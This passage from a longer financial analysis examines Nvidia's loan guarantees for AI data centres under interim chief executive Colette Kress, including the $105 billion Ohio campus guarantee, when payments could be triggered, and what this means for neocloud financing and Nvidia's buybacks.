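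### Nvidia's guarantees under Colette Kress

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors five days later that the board did not intend to bring him back. Kress, now interim chief executive as well as finance chief, said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that she described this as a clarification and not a change of policy.

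The same article cites reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's deals and had cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. She may well have been more cautious than Huang, but the smaller guarantee also covers much less of the campus.

Nvidia's guarantees had grown before Huang left. The maximum it could owe rose by $9.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October, to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee accounts for $105 billion of that, unchanged from August, so Nvidia's other guarantees nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

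EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee by 25 October. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Ohio guarantee cannot cost Nvidia anything until the first data centre there is ready.

Reports differ on when Nvidia's promises begin. Technopolis News applied Kress's conditions to Ohio, where it said the guarantee would start only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute were under way. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, published in August, sets a later starting point for Ohio and lists the neocloud agreements separately:

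| Commitment | Maximum in October | When Nvidia could have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio campus | $105 billion | After a data centre is ready for service, if OpenAI defaults |
| Other guarantees | About $13 billion | If a partner defaults |
| Neoclouds' spare capacity | $32 billion | If other customers do not use the capacity |

The two accounts of Ohio are compatible, since finishing a data centre takes money, land and power. But a project that has only secured financing is still years from being ready for service. If SB Energy cannot fund its power plants, for example, the guarantee may never start.

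A requirement to secure financing first would matter more to neoclouds. Nvidia's promise would depend on the lender's commitment, but the lender may refuse to commit without Nvidia's promise. The usual solution is to sign both contracts together, with each taking effect only if the other does. The lender would still have to support the neocloud until construction is finished. The neocloud in the earlier example owes $105 million a year in loan payments. A one-year delay would leave it without rent or help from Nvidia, so the lender would want a cash reserve of about $105 million.

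Nvidia became more selective even though it could afford to support many more customers. In September its board authorized an additional $150 billion in share buybacks. Nvidia says it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October. At that rate, a little over a year of payments would equal the most it could owe on its guarantees. Customers it turns down will have to put up more of their own cash, find another guarantor, or pay rates closer to Fermi's than to SpaceX's.
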